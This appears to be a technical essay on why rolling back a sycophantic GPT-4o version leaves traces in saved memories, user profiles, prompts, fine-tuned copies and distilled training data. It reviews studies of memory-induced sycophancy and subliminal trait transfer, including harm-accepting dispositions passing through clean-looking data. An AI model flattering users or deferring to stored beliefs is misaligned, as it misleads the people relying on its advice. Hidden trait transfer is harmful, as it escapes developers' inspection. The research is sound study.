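To get rid of the verdict on her plan, the candle seller would have to delete both the saved memory and the April 26 chat. She would also have to check the summary, her other chats, her uploaded files and any connected apps. If she had emailed a friend that ChatGPT called her plan exceptional, and then connected her email account, ChatGPT could retrieve the verdict from that email. Deleting the chat would also remove any useful work in it, such as a table of suppliers.

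Archiving a chat may no longer keep it from influencing later ones. Willison concluded in 2025 that he could archive a silly conversation for this purpose, but OpenAI currently instructs users to remove unwanted information from archived chats too, which suggests that ChatGPT can still draw on them.

The option to restore an earlier version of saved memories comes closest to a rollback of $u$. OpenAI introduced it in October 2025, nearly six months too late for users who wanted to restore their memories as they were on April 23. Like a weight rollback, it can undo good changes along with bad ones. A user who restored an old version to remove a saved compliment could also lose a note about a new allergy.

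Before deleting anything, a user can test whether stored information affects the replies. A temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" uses no memories or custom instructions, so the candle seller could ask about her plan both there and in an ordinary new chat. Because replies vary by chance, she should repeat the question several times in each. If only the ordinary chats praise the plan, something in $u$ is probably responsible. If both kinds do, deleting memories won't help much.

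These controls all depend on the user suspecting a problem, and a user who believed the praise has no reason to look for one in the settings.

### Removing memories by date or model version

OpenAI could clean up accounts itself by finding the memories that date from the flawed period. For saved memories, it already has much of the information it needs. Dash and colleagues found that each message in a user's exported data includes its creation time and the name of the model, and they could trace every saved memory to the message that triggered it. OpenAI's records evidently contained these links, although the company had written in 2024 that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations".

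Dates alone would only roughly identify which memories were saved under the flawed weights. The update reached users over April 24 and 25, and the rollback reached free users before subscribers. On April 29, two people could have saved memories in the same minute, one with the flawed weights and one with the restored weights. Deleting every memory saved from April 24 to 29 would also remove sound ones from accounts that did not yet have the update or had already been rolled back.

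The model's name may not show which version wrote a reply either. The profiles that Rehberger and Willison extracted list the share of past chats with each model under names such as "gpt-4o", which covered both the flawed version and the one OpenAI restored. If OpenAI's records use the same labels, OpenAI cannot use them to tell the two apart. A provider would need to store an identifier for the exact checkpoint with every reply.

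Even labeling each memory with the checkpoint that wrote it would miss some affected memories. Suppose the candle seller returns to her old chat on May 3 and the restored model saves a note about her "exceptional" plan. Its date and checkpoint would both look safe, but the note repeats a judgment from April 26. To catch it, OpenAI would have to record which earlier messages each memory draws on and which checkpoint wrote those messages.

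Profiles built from many chats are harder to clean. Suppose that a share $f$ of a user's chats took place with the flawed version, and that a sentence in the profile draws on $n$ chats picked at random. The chance that the sentence depends on at least one flawed chat is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If $f$ is 2%, this comes to 33% for a sentence based on 20 chats and 87% for one based on 100. Deleting every such sentence would remove most of a detailed profile, even though flattery had affected very little of it.

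Rebuilding the profile would be more precise. The background process could run again on the user's chats and leave out the flawed version's replies. This would keep what the user said that week and discard ChatGPT's verdicts, but it works only if the original chats still exist. It would also keep any verdicts that the user had repeated in their own messages.

### Whether to delete without asking

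Most notes from the flawed week were probably true and useful. A person who told ChatGPT about a nut allergy on April 27 still needs it to remember, even if it was flattering them at the time. Some users treat saved memories as settings and store detailed rules for their work in them, as several people in Deltarune's thread explained. If such a rule were deleted without notice, they might find out only when something went wrong. The case against deletion is strongest for the few memories that users explicitly asked ChatGPT to save.

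OpenAI could delete only the memories that contain flattery, but it would have to judge which ones do. A memory that calls a user's candle plan exceptional may be accurate. OpenAI would also have to examine private material. Dash and colleagues found personal data in 28% of the memories they studied, and health information or other especially sensitive data in 7%. An automated check would expose less of this data to staff than a human review, but it would make more mistakes.

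On the other hand, users never asked for most of these notes, and ChatGPT already changes its memory without users' approval. Since October 2025 it has been able to move less important saved memories into the background, and dreaming now continually rewrites its profile of the user. Anyone who objects to all unrequested changes would therefore have to object to the normal system too. The objection is weaker when applied to rebuilding an automatic profile than to deleting a note that a user dictated.

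Marking the affected saved memories is better than deleting them. OpenAI could stop using them, show them to the user with a short explanation, and offer to keep, edit or delete each one. It could also suggest more accurate wording, such as "On April 26, ChatGPT called the user's candle plan exceptional", which preserves the record and makes clear to the next model whose opinion it was. Some users would ignore the notice, and those who most enjoyed the praise would be the most likely to keep those memories, so OpenAI should not use a marked memory until the user has made a choice.

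## Experiments on how stored memories change later answers

A note left over from a flawed version matters only if it changes what the restored model writes. Four studies from 2026 each measured how strongly stored information affects a model's answers by giving the same weights, $\theta$, different information about the user, $u$, and comparing the results. They mainly studied memory-induced sycophancy, which comes from stored information about the user rather than from the current message.

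### How often models follow a stored belief

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models on 500 cases. Each case had a question and 4 to 16 memories about an invented user, placed in a system prompt modeled on prompts that people had extracted from chatbots. The cases were of three kinds:

- In 200 cases, some memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life, such as schooling when the question was about health. A good answer would ignore them.
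- In another 200, the question called for a neutral answer, but the memories recorded the user's beliefs, identity or claimed expertise.
- In the last 100, a good answer needed the memories. These cases expose models that seem safe only because they ignore memory altogether.

Another model judged the replies. In the first two groups, a model failed a case if at least one of its three replies showed clear improper influence. The median failure rate was 53% for unrelated memories and almost 98% for sycophancy. Five of the models show how much the results varied:

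| Model | Unrelated memories affected the reply | Sycophancy | Helpful memories missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning effort) | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning version) | 91% | 100% | 12% |

GPT-4o rarely brought up unrelated memories, but it didn't fully use helpful ones in about half the cases. It still deferred to stored beliefs in 88% of the sycophancy cases. If the version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 behaved similarly, an approving note could easily have affected its advice.

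These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search that favored combinations of memories and questions likely to make models fail. Counting a case as failed after one bad reply in three also raises the figures. If every case were equally hard and GPT-5.2 failed each reply with probability $p$, then

$$1 - (1-p)^3 = 0.59 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.26$$

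If instead the same 59% of cases failed every time, the rate per reply would be 59%. The true rate must be between these two figures.

Two controls show that the memories caused much of the failure. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped the memories between cases, failures from unrelated memories fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Removing the memories also substantially reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it, so the memories were amplifying a tendency the models already had.

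### When a memory should not decide the answer

A stored preference can be a good guide to one question and a bad guide to the next. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, built five tasks around this distinction:

| Task | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Objective facts | Ignore the memory as evidence: liking a city does not make it a capital |
| Scope | Apply the memory only where it belongs: a taste for short texts should not strip a team report of required detail |
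| Conflict with evidence | Follow the evidence: a favorite laptop should not outrank one with better specifications |
| Changed preferences | Use the current preference and drop the old one |
| Personalization | Use the memory to improve the answer |

The experiments used two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with seven memory systems, which store information from past conversations and retrieve some of it for a new question. On objective facts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74% of the time without memory and 56% to 63% with it. The share of answers that matched the user's mistaken belief rose from 19% without memory to between 32% and 43% with it.

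Even without seeing the memory, the model chose the same wrong answer as the user 19% of the time. The memories therefore added 13 to 24 percentage points. Without this baseline, they would have appeared to account for the whole 32% to 43%.

Stronger models may be better at weighing a memory against evidence. Given the full earlier dialogue, Qwen3-8B followed the evidence in fewer than 1% of the conflict cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 60%.

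With Mem0, one of the memory systems, Qwen3-8B answered 53% of the questions about changed preferences correctly when it received only the updated preference. That fell to 26% when it received both the old and the new one. Users who tell a chatbot that a preference has changed may therefore need to delete the old note too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash handled changed preferences much better with most of the memory systems, so deleting old notes may matter less with newer models.

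### True memories can mislead too

Even accurate memories can cause trouble. Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) put together 75 cases in *MemAdapter* in which every memory was accurate, harmless and relevant but did not settle the question. In one example, the user is a cardiologist. That memory should make the model's explanation of heart treatment more technical, but it should not lead the model to recommend the user's preferred treatment when the patient's results favor another.

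Ning and colleagues took 25 cases from each of three existing tests and asked every question with and without the memories, keeping everything else the same:

| Source of the cases | Correct without memories | Correct with memories |
|---|---|---|
| *MemSyco-Bench* | 96% (24 of 25) | 68% (17) |
| *PersistBench* | 100% (25) | 84% (21) |
| *MemTrapBench*, a test of how memories distort reasoning | 92% (23) | 80% (20) |

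Across the 75 cases, 14 correct answers became wrong, all moving toward the memory, and none of the three wrong answers became right. If memories had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 8,000 tries. The size of the effect is much less certain, because each case counts for 4 percentage points in its row and the researchers chose or rewrote cases to isolate the effect.

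After a rollback, even an accurate note, like the one about the candle seller leaving her job, could lead the restored model to treat a decision as settled, so checking old memories for false statements would not be enough.

### What a memory system leaves out

An assistant's corrections can disappear when a program turns a conversation into memories. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 on moral choices. For each question, one model played a user with a mistaken view and another played an assistant that politely corrected the user, usually without changing the user's mind.

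They then put the question to five models under five conditions: with no earlier context, with the full chat, and with the memories that three commercial systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had made from the chat. To separate the effect of the context from the model's own ignorance, they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with no context:

$$\text{sycophancy rate} = \frac{\text{correct answers that switched to the user's mistake}}{\text{all answers correct without context}}$$

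On the moral questions, every model did far worse with memories than with the full chat:

| Model | Full chat | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate rose from 1.5% with the full chat to between 2.8% and 4.3% with memories. MiniMax 2.5 was slightly less sycophantic with MemOS than with the full chat, so the paper's claim that memory increases sycophancy "across all conditions" is a little too strong.

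Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, the step that picks out what to store. Mem0 kept little more than one short note from each moral conversation, usually the user's opinion without the assistant's objection. But the way a prompt presents the information also mattered. Across the memory systems, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was 31.2%. Replacing the memories with the full chat, while still presenting it as memory, reduced the rate to 21.4%. Keeping the memories but presenting them as chat history reduced it to 20.0%.

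### When the earlier assistant was a flatterer

One part of the study resembles a flawed version writing to a user's account. Bensal and colleagues varied the behavior of the assistant in the earlier chat, making it supportive (it agreed with the mistake) or critical (it challenged the mistake). They also tried a user who gave in and admitted the error. The sycophancy rates on moral questions were:

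| Earlier chat | Full chat | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive assistant, user keeps the mistaken view | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Critical assistant, user keeps the mistaken view | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Critical assistant, user admits the error | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

The full-chat column is relevant to people who reopen an old conversation after a rollback. The answering model was about three times as likely to adopt the user's mistake when the assistant in the chat was agreeable as when it was critical. Flattering replies in $h$ can therefore influence a model that did not write them.

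The effect of stored memories depends on the memory system. Zep seems to store some of the assistant's position, so later answers were worse when the assistant had agreed with the user in the earlier chat. Mem0 took its notes from the user's side of the chat, and it made little difference whether the assistant had flattered or criticized the user. With a system like Mem0, notes from a week when the model was flawed might do little more damage than notes from any other week in which the user was wrong.

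That comparison assumes that users say the same things to both assistants, but they may not. Someone who hears a good objection may change their mind and retract what they said, and with Mem0 a retraction cut the sycophancy rate from 42.1% to 6.9%. A flattering version gives its users fewer reasons to retract anything, so it could leave harmful memories behind even if the memory system stored none of its flattery.

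### What reduces the effect, and at what cost

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, the system with the worst results. They also ran a separate test of factual recall from long conversations, to see whether each change made the memory less useful:

| Change | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Accuracy on factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
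| Warn the model that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Include the assistant's side when extracting memories | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Store a prose summary of both sides instead of short notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The last two changes reduced sycophancy without hurting recall, but neither is ready for use. The researchers included the assistant's side by relabeling its messages as the user's, and the resulting notes often attributed both the mistake and the correction to the user. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse as conversations accumulated.

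Both changes also depend on the assistant being right. Storing its words helped in these chats because it corrected the user. If a flawed version had praised the candle plan, a faithful summary would have stored the praise. Zep had a higher sycophancy rate after chats with a supportive assistant, which is consistent with this. A memory system that preserves good corrections can also preserve more of a flawed version's influence after a rollback.

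Filtering out memories before the model sees them has a more obvious drawback, because it can remove helpful ones too. Pulipaka and colleagues excluded every memory whose similarity to the question was below a set minimum. Raising the minimum from 0% to 60% reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but increased failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Having another model choose the memories increased failures to use helpful ones only from 19% to 27%, but left sycophancy almost unchanged. A stored belief is often relevant to the question, so a filter for relevance doesn't remove it.

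Prompts take fewer resources, but their effects are inconsistent. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. With the full dialogue, its accuracy when memories conflicted with evidence rose by 31.6 percentage points, but its accuracy on personalization fell by 13 to 21 points across the setups they tried. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered its average result by 10 to 28 points in every setup. An automatically optimized prompt in *PersistBench* struck a better balance by telling models to sort memories by relevance and never treat the user's beliefs as fact.

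Researchers still disagree about whether warning a model about its memories harms personalization. When Ning and colleagues tested the warning from *Recalling Too Well* on the same model and tasks, personalization accuracy rose from 49% to 82% with a basic retrieval system. Differences in the wording of the warnings may explain some of the disagreement with Xiang and colleagues. But just grouping the same memories under headings also raised accuracy to 82%, so much of the gain may have come from the prompt's format rather than from caution about memory.

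Ning and colleagues' own method, also called MemAdapter, works on memories after the system has retrieved them:

1. For each memory, the model imagines several tasks in which it might come up, and works out what the memory could and could not justify in each.
2. It then looks at the actual question and writes an instruction for each memory. For the cardiologist, this might be "use this to choose the technical level, not the treatment".
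3. It writes the answer under those instructions and checks that each claim has suitable support.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and five memory systems, the method reduced sycophancy failures on *PersistBench* by 21 to 31 percentage points, to between 51% and 58.5%. Failures to use helpful memories changed by no more than 3 points with four of the systems and rose from 3% to 9% with the fifth. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol became more accurate overall on *MemSyco-Bench*, but its personalization score fell by 4 to 9 points with three of the five memory systems. The method also takes several steps of model output per answer, which makes replies slower and more expensive.

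### Memories written by one model and read by another

All four studies vary the memories or how the model uses them. None of them tests a restored model on memories that a flawed version of it wrote. The supportive assistant in *Recalling Too Well* comes closest, but a prompt made it agreeable, whereas GPT-4o's flattery came from training.

Some experiments use separate writers and readers, but they measure other things. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model condensed 48 invented histories into notes, then answered 160 questions per history from its own notes and from the other model's. The answers were random codes that neither model could have learned in training, so a correct answer had to come from the notes.

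When Qwen and Llama each read the other's notes instead of their own, one model's accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points and the other's fell by 13.3. The gain was presumably Llama's, because an earlier check found that Qwen's notes had kept 86% of the necessary evidence and Llama's 65%. When the models stored facts as records in a fixed format, switching writers made practically no difference. A model's note-taking habits therefore matter most when it can choose what to include and how to phrase it, as ChatGPT can with saved memories.

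Goyal and Ray also tried to repair inherited notes, aiming for at least 90% of the accuracy the new reader achieved with its own notes. Rewriting the notes without the original history failed in all 48 cases. With the history, repair succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one of the two directions. This supports rebuilding a ChatGPT profile from the original chats after a rollback, rather than asking the restored model to edit the flawed model's notes.

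Other work confirms that one model can use another's memories. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Claude's word error rate in correcting speech transcripts fell from 6.68% to 6.08% after it read a memory written by a MiniMax model. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that memory from a different model was often better than none, though sometimes worse than the model's own. *MIGRO* (2026) moved stored memories between successive Qwen models and to other model families, and measured the quality of the answers. If useful information carries over to a different model, a flattering verdict probably can too.

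No published experiment appears to measure sycophancy when one model version writes the memories and another reads them. The claim that flattery in memory survives a rollback is therefore an inference from the findings that models follow stored beliefs and that they can use notes they did not write.

### An experiment that would measure it

A direct test would cross two sets of weights with two sets of memories. "Affected" memories are those written by the flawed version, and "clean" ones are those that the restored version writes for the same users. A provider that had kept both checkpoints could run it as follows:

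1. Take a few hundred simulated users, each with facts, plans and some mistaken beliefs.
2. Let every user talk to the flawed version and, separately, to the restored version, with the same system prompt and the same rules for saving memories.
3. Give each set of memories to each version, in new conversations.
4. Ask neutral questions, such as whether to sign a lease, several times in each of the four combinations.
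5. Have judges who do not know the combination mark the sycophantic replies.

For the last step, *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) offers a scale for the role a remembered claim plays in a reply, from none, through background assumption and factual premise, to decision rule. This would catch a reply that contains no praise but still takes the candle plan for granted.

The simulated users should take part in two runs. In the first, they send identical messages to both versions, which isolates differences in what each version stores. In the second, they react to the replies, so a user can back down when criticized. The second run therefore includes the indirect damage that the retraction results in *Recalling Too Well* suggest.

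Suppose that the test gave these results. All four figures are invented:

| Share of sycophantic replies | Clean memories | Affected memories |
|---|---|---|
| Restored weights | 5% | 9% |
| Flawed weights | 18% | 26% |

Before the rollback, a user with affected memories gets sycophantic replies 26% of the time. Afterwards the rate is 9%, compared with 5% if the flawed version had never existed. The reversal share, the fraction of the excess that the remedy removes, is

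$$\frac{26 - 9}{26 - 5} = \frac{17}{21} \approx 81\%$$

The other 4 points, or 19% of the excess, come from the memories. A provider that tested the restored weights only on empty accounts would probably find a rate close to 5% and conclude that the rollback had worked completely.

The combination of flawed weights and clean memories shows that cleaning the accounts without a rollback would reduce the rate from 26% to 18%, a reversal share of 8/21, or 38%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because the memories and the weights reinforce each other in this example. Affected memories add 8 points under the flawed weights but only 4 under the restored ones, and either remedy removes the extra 4.

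An average can hide a serious problem for a few people, as it did with the Claude Code bug. If one account in ten held affected memories, an overall rate of 9% could mean 5% in the unaffected accounts and 45% in the affected ones. The provider should therefore also report results by account.

The experiment would need about 630 independent replies in each combination to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 9%, and more if many of the replies came from the same simulated user. Even with 1,000 independent replies in each, the margin of error on the 81% would be about 10 percentage points.

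OpenAI could run this test on GPT-4o if it still has the April 2025 weights. Outside researchers could train an open-weight model to flatter users, let it write memories, and give those memories to the model as it was before that training. This would show whether flattery can persist through stored memories after a rollback, but not how much of it persisted that way in ChatGPT.

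## Prompts, fine-tuned models and training data made with a flawed version

While a flawed version is in service, developers may adjust their prompts to it, fine-tune their own copy of it, or use its replies as training data for another model. The prompts, fine-tuned models and training data stay in the developers' code or accounts when the provider restores the older weights.

### Prompts that compensate for a flaw

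Suppose a company's software calls a model through an alias to review business plans, and the provider moves the alias to a version that flatters. The company adds a line to the prompt: "Name at least three serious weaknesses before saying anything positive." The reviews improve. Two weeks later the provider points the alias back to the older version, which already criticized weak plans. The line is still in the prompt, so the older version looks for three serious weaknesses in every plan, including the good ones.

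After a rollback, a leftover instruction can overcorrect if it pushes the model in a direction, such as "be more critical" or "write less". Its effect adds to the model's default behavior, which the rollback changes. A ban, such as Codex's line about goblins, can't overcorrect in this way because it aims for zero mentions, whatever the default.

Nobody appears to have measured this kind of overcorrection after a rollback. The closest evidence concerns upgrades. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task. They ran the prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. In 22.9% of cases, the newer version met a requirement less often than the older one. Regressions of more than 20% were almost twice as common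 for unstated requirements, at 5.9%, as for stated ones.

The tests covered only moves from older versions to newer ones, so applying the result to rollbacks is an inference. It is fairly safe if the prompt stays the same, because a rollback then restores whatever the older version did better and loses every improvement the newer version made.

The effect of a rollback is harder to predict for prompts that developers changed while using the newer version. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. A developer who noticed might have added "use headings and bullet points" to the prompt. After a return to the May version, which formatted its replies this way more often without being asked, the same line could produce too many headings.

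An older experiment gives figures for a prompt chosen for the wrong version. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, had models from the GPT-3.5 family label 174 GitHub discussions as toxic or not. These are the results for two of their four prompts on two snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, with the number of correct labels worked out from the percentages:

| Prompt | March 2023 snapshot | June 2023 snapshot |
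|---|---|---|
| Detailed description of toxicity | 86.8% (151 correct) | 85.6% (149) |
| Short instruction after the text | 79.9% (139 correct) | 86.2% (150) |

On the June snapshot, the short instruction labeled one more discussion correctly than the next best of the four prompts. If a developer had adopted it and the provider had then rolled back to the March snapshot, the software would have labeled 12 fewer discussions correctly than with the detailed prompt. On the study's other dataset, the detailed prompt was best on both snapshots, so a rollback would not have caused this kind of loss.

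### Fine-tuned copies of a snapshot

Some providers let customers train a model further on their own examples, such as past replies to customer complaints. This training starts from a particular snapshot:

$$\theta_{\text{custom}} = \theta_{\text{snapshot}} + \Delta_{\text{customer}}$$

Any flaw in the snapshot's weights is therefore present when the customer's training begins. A common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes this especially plain. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For one weight matrix $W_0$, the result is

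$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices, the rank $r$ limits how complex the addition can be, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The flawed $W_0$ stays in the sum. (OpenAI does not publish the details of its own fine-tuning method.)

The customer's training could still counteract the flaw. Examples of frank replies to complaints might make a flattering model franker, whereas examples of sorted invoices probably wouldn't. No published study appears to measure how much of a snapshot's flaw survives this kind of training, but one result suggests that sycophancy can persist through training on something else. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in an open model, OLMo-3-7B, after each stage of its later training. The rate rose from 12% to 32% in one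 stage and stayed about the same through the next, which rewarded verifiably correct answers.

When the provider changes its default model, a customer's fine-tuned copy stays as it was. To remove an inherited flaw, the customer has to train again from a snapshot without the flaw and repeat any tests the first copy passed. The flawed April 2025 version of GPT-4o probably did not affect fine-tuning customers, because OpenAI does not appear to have offered it as a dated snapshot.

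### When the base snapshot retires

OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same day as the snapshot they came from. Models fine-tuned from the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots will therefore stop working on January 14, 2027. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages, and existing customers will be unable to start new training from January 6, 2027. A customer who discovers an inherited flaw after that date can keep using the flawed model until its base snapshot shuts down, but cannot train a replacement through the self-serve service.

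Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, retires training first and deployment (the use of finished copies) later. For GPT-4.1, training ends when the base model retires, and existing copies run for another year, according to a Microsoft post from before April 2026. The post gives March 31, 2027, as the last day for copies of the August 2024 GPT-4o snapshot, 11 weeks after OpenAI's deadline. The extra time helps customers who are happy with their copy, but a flawed copy can also do harm for longer.

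Google Cloud blocks new access to a model for tuning on Vertex AI one month before the model retires. What happens to models that have already been tuned is less clear. In a forum thread titled *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, a user named Cristobal wrote that his tuned model showed an expiry date of February 5, 2026, the same date as its base model's discontinuation. He asked whether he would have to pay for the tuning again. The respondent said that his model was supported "at this time" and referred him to the documentation.

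A flawed copy will eventually reach its retirement date, but the customer's training examples will remain. If the flawed version wrote some of them, the replacement may learn from them too.

### Traits that pass through training data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This method, called distillation, is a cheap way to build a smaller model. Mentions of goblins spread in OpenAI's models partly through examples that a model had written, but OpenAI could find those examples by searching for the word "goblin". In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a less visible kind of transfer that they named subliminal learning, in which a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to the trait.

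The experiment has since been repeated on open models by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. It works as follows:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves, say, pandas.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 random number sequences.
3. A filter rejects any answer that is not a properly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
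4. They fine-tune a student on these numbers, starting from the same model as the teacher but without the panda prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal and compare it with a control student, which learned from numbers written without any such prompt.

The panda student named pandas more often than the control did. The effect was much larger for some politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred Trump, Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

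Inspecting the numbers would not have helped much. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would pick the teacher's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

However, Ministral 8B showed almost none of the effect, and Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

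Subliminal learning can transfer skills as well as preferences such as a favorite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words. They then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, after removing anything about counting letters or spelling. The student's accuracy at letter counting rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and a different training setup raised it to 59.8%. A control for the first setup scored 26.6%. They describe the results as an existence proof and say they have not established how much such transfer matters in commercial training.

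### How much a shared base matters

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Nemotron, a different model, on the letter-counting teacher's answers. Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

The theoretical reason is easiest to see when the changes are small. Say the teacher has weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$ and the student starts at $\theta_0$. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on number sequences respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If training reduces the squared difference, the student's first step is

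$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The step cannot point away from the teacher's change, and that change includes the trait. A student with a different base has a different $J$, and the guarantee disappears.

The theory covers models that share a base but have different weights, as a flawed version and its successor often do. After a rollback, data written by the flawed version could therefore affect the provider's next update more than it would affect a competitor's model.

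A shared base is not strictly necessary, though. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of experiments on small models and counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control. These are some of the results for Pythia models, trained on the teacher's numbers:

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
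|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Tang and colleagues also tried a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. Students with a different base model from the teacher's acquired the preference too, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. A developer who uses this method therefore can't rely on changing the base model for protection.

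Researchers also disagree about how fragile subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a LoRA addition. Tang and colleagues did find the effect with full training, though in a much smaller model, so "artifact" is probably too strong. Many developers use LoRA, so an effect confined to it would still matter to them.

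Nief and colleagues also found that, in one setup, a student with a learned preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%, so a developer who tested the student only without a system prompt could easily have missed the preference.

All of these teachers got their traits on purpose. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that biases which arise naturally may transfer differently.

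### Correct answers that carry a disposition

Few developers train a model on random numbers. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used something closer to normal practice, correct answers to science and technology questions. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a business goal. Both answered the same questions, and the researchers kept only questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly. They then trained three smaller models on the answers and measured how often each student avoided a harmful option in business scenarios:

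| Student | Cautious teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 points |

Neither student had the same base model as its teacher. The third student, Ministral 8B, also shifted in the expected directions, although it had barely responded to the number sequences in the other study, so a model that resists one kind of data may still respond to another. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model and depended on the student.

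About 2% of the tokens accounted for much of the difference. At these points, the two teachers would have produced different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these tokens out of training reduced the gap to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.5 for Granite. A developer needs both teachers to find these tokens, and an outside customer will rarely have both after a rollback.

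The effect persisted after another model rewrote the answers. Further training on preferences made the students more cautious, but those taught by the harm-accepting model remained less cautious than those taught by the original Qwen3-32B. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise cites earlier research in which hidden traits survived faithful paraphrasing.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

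The rise in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues measured came from preference training. Each training example pairs a "chosen" answer with a "rejected" answer to the same prompt, and training makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. They measured sycophancy by pushing back on the model's correct answers to 1,000 factual questions, with lines such as "That's wrong!", and counting how often it switched to a wrong answer.

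Only 11 of about 260,000 training examples contained a factual correction by the user, and none of these showed the assistant giving in to a false claim. Sycophancy depended on which models had written the answers. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B had written every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, and the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%.

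Across 15 pairs of teachers, Blank and colleagues could predict much of the student's sycophancy ($R^2 = 0.76$) from

$$\ln\frac{s_{\text{chosen}}}{s_{\text{rejected}}}$$

where each $s$ is the sycophancy rate of the teacher that wrote that set of answers. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so some other difference between large and small models may explain part of the correlation.

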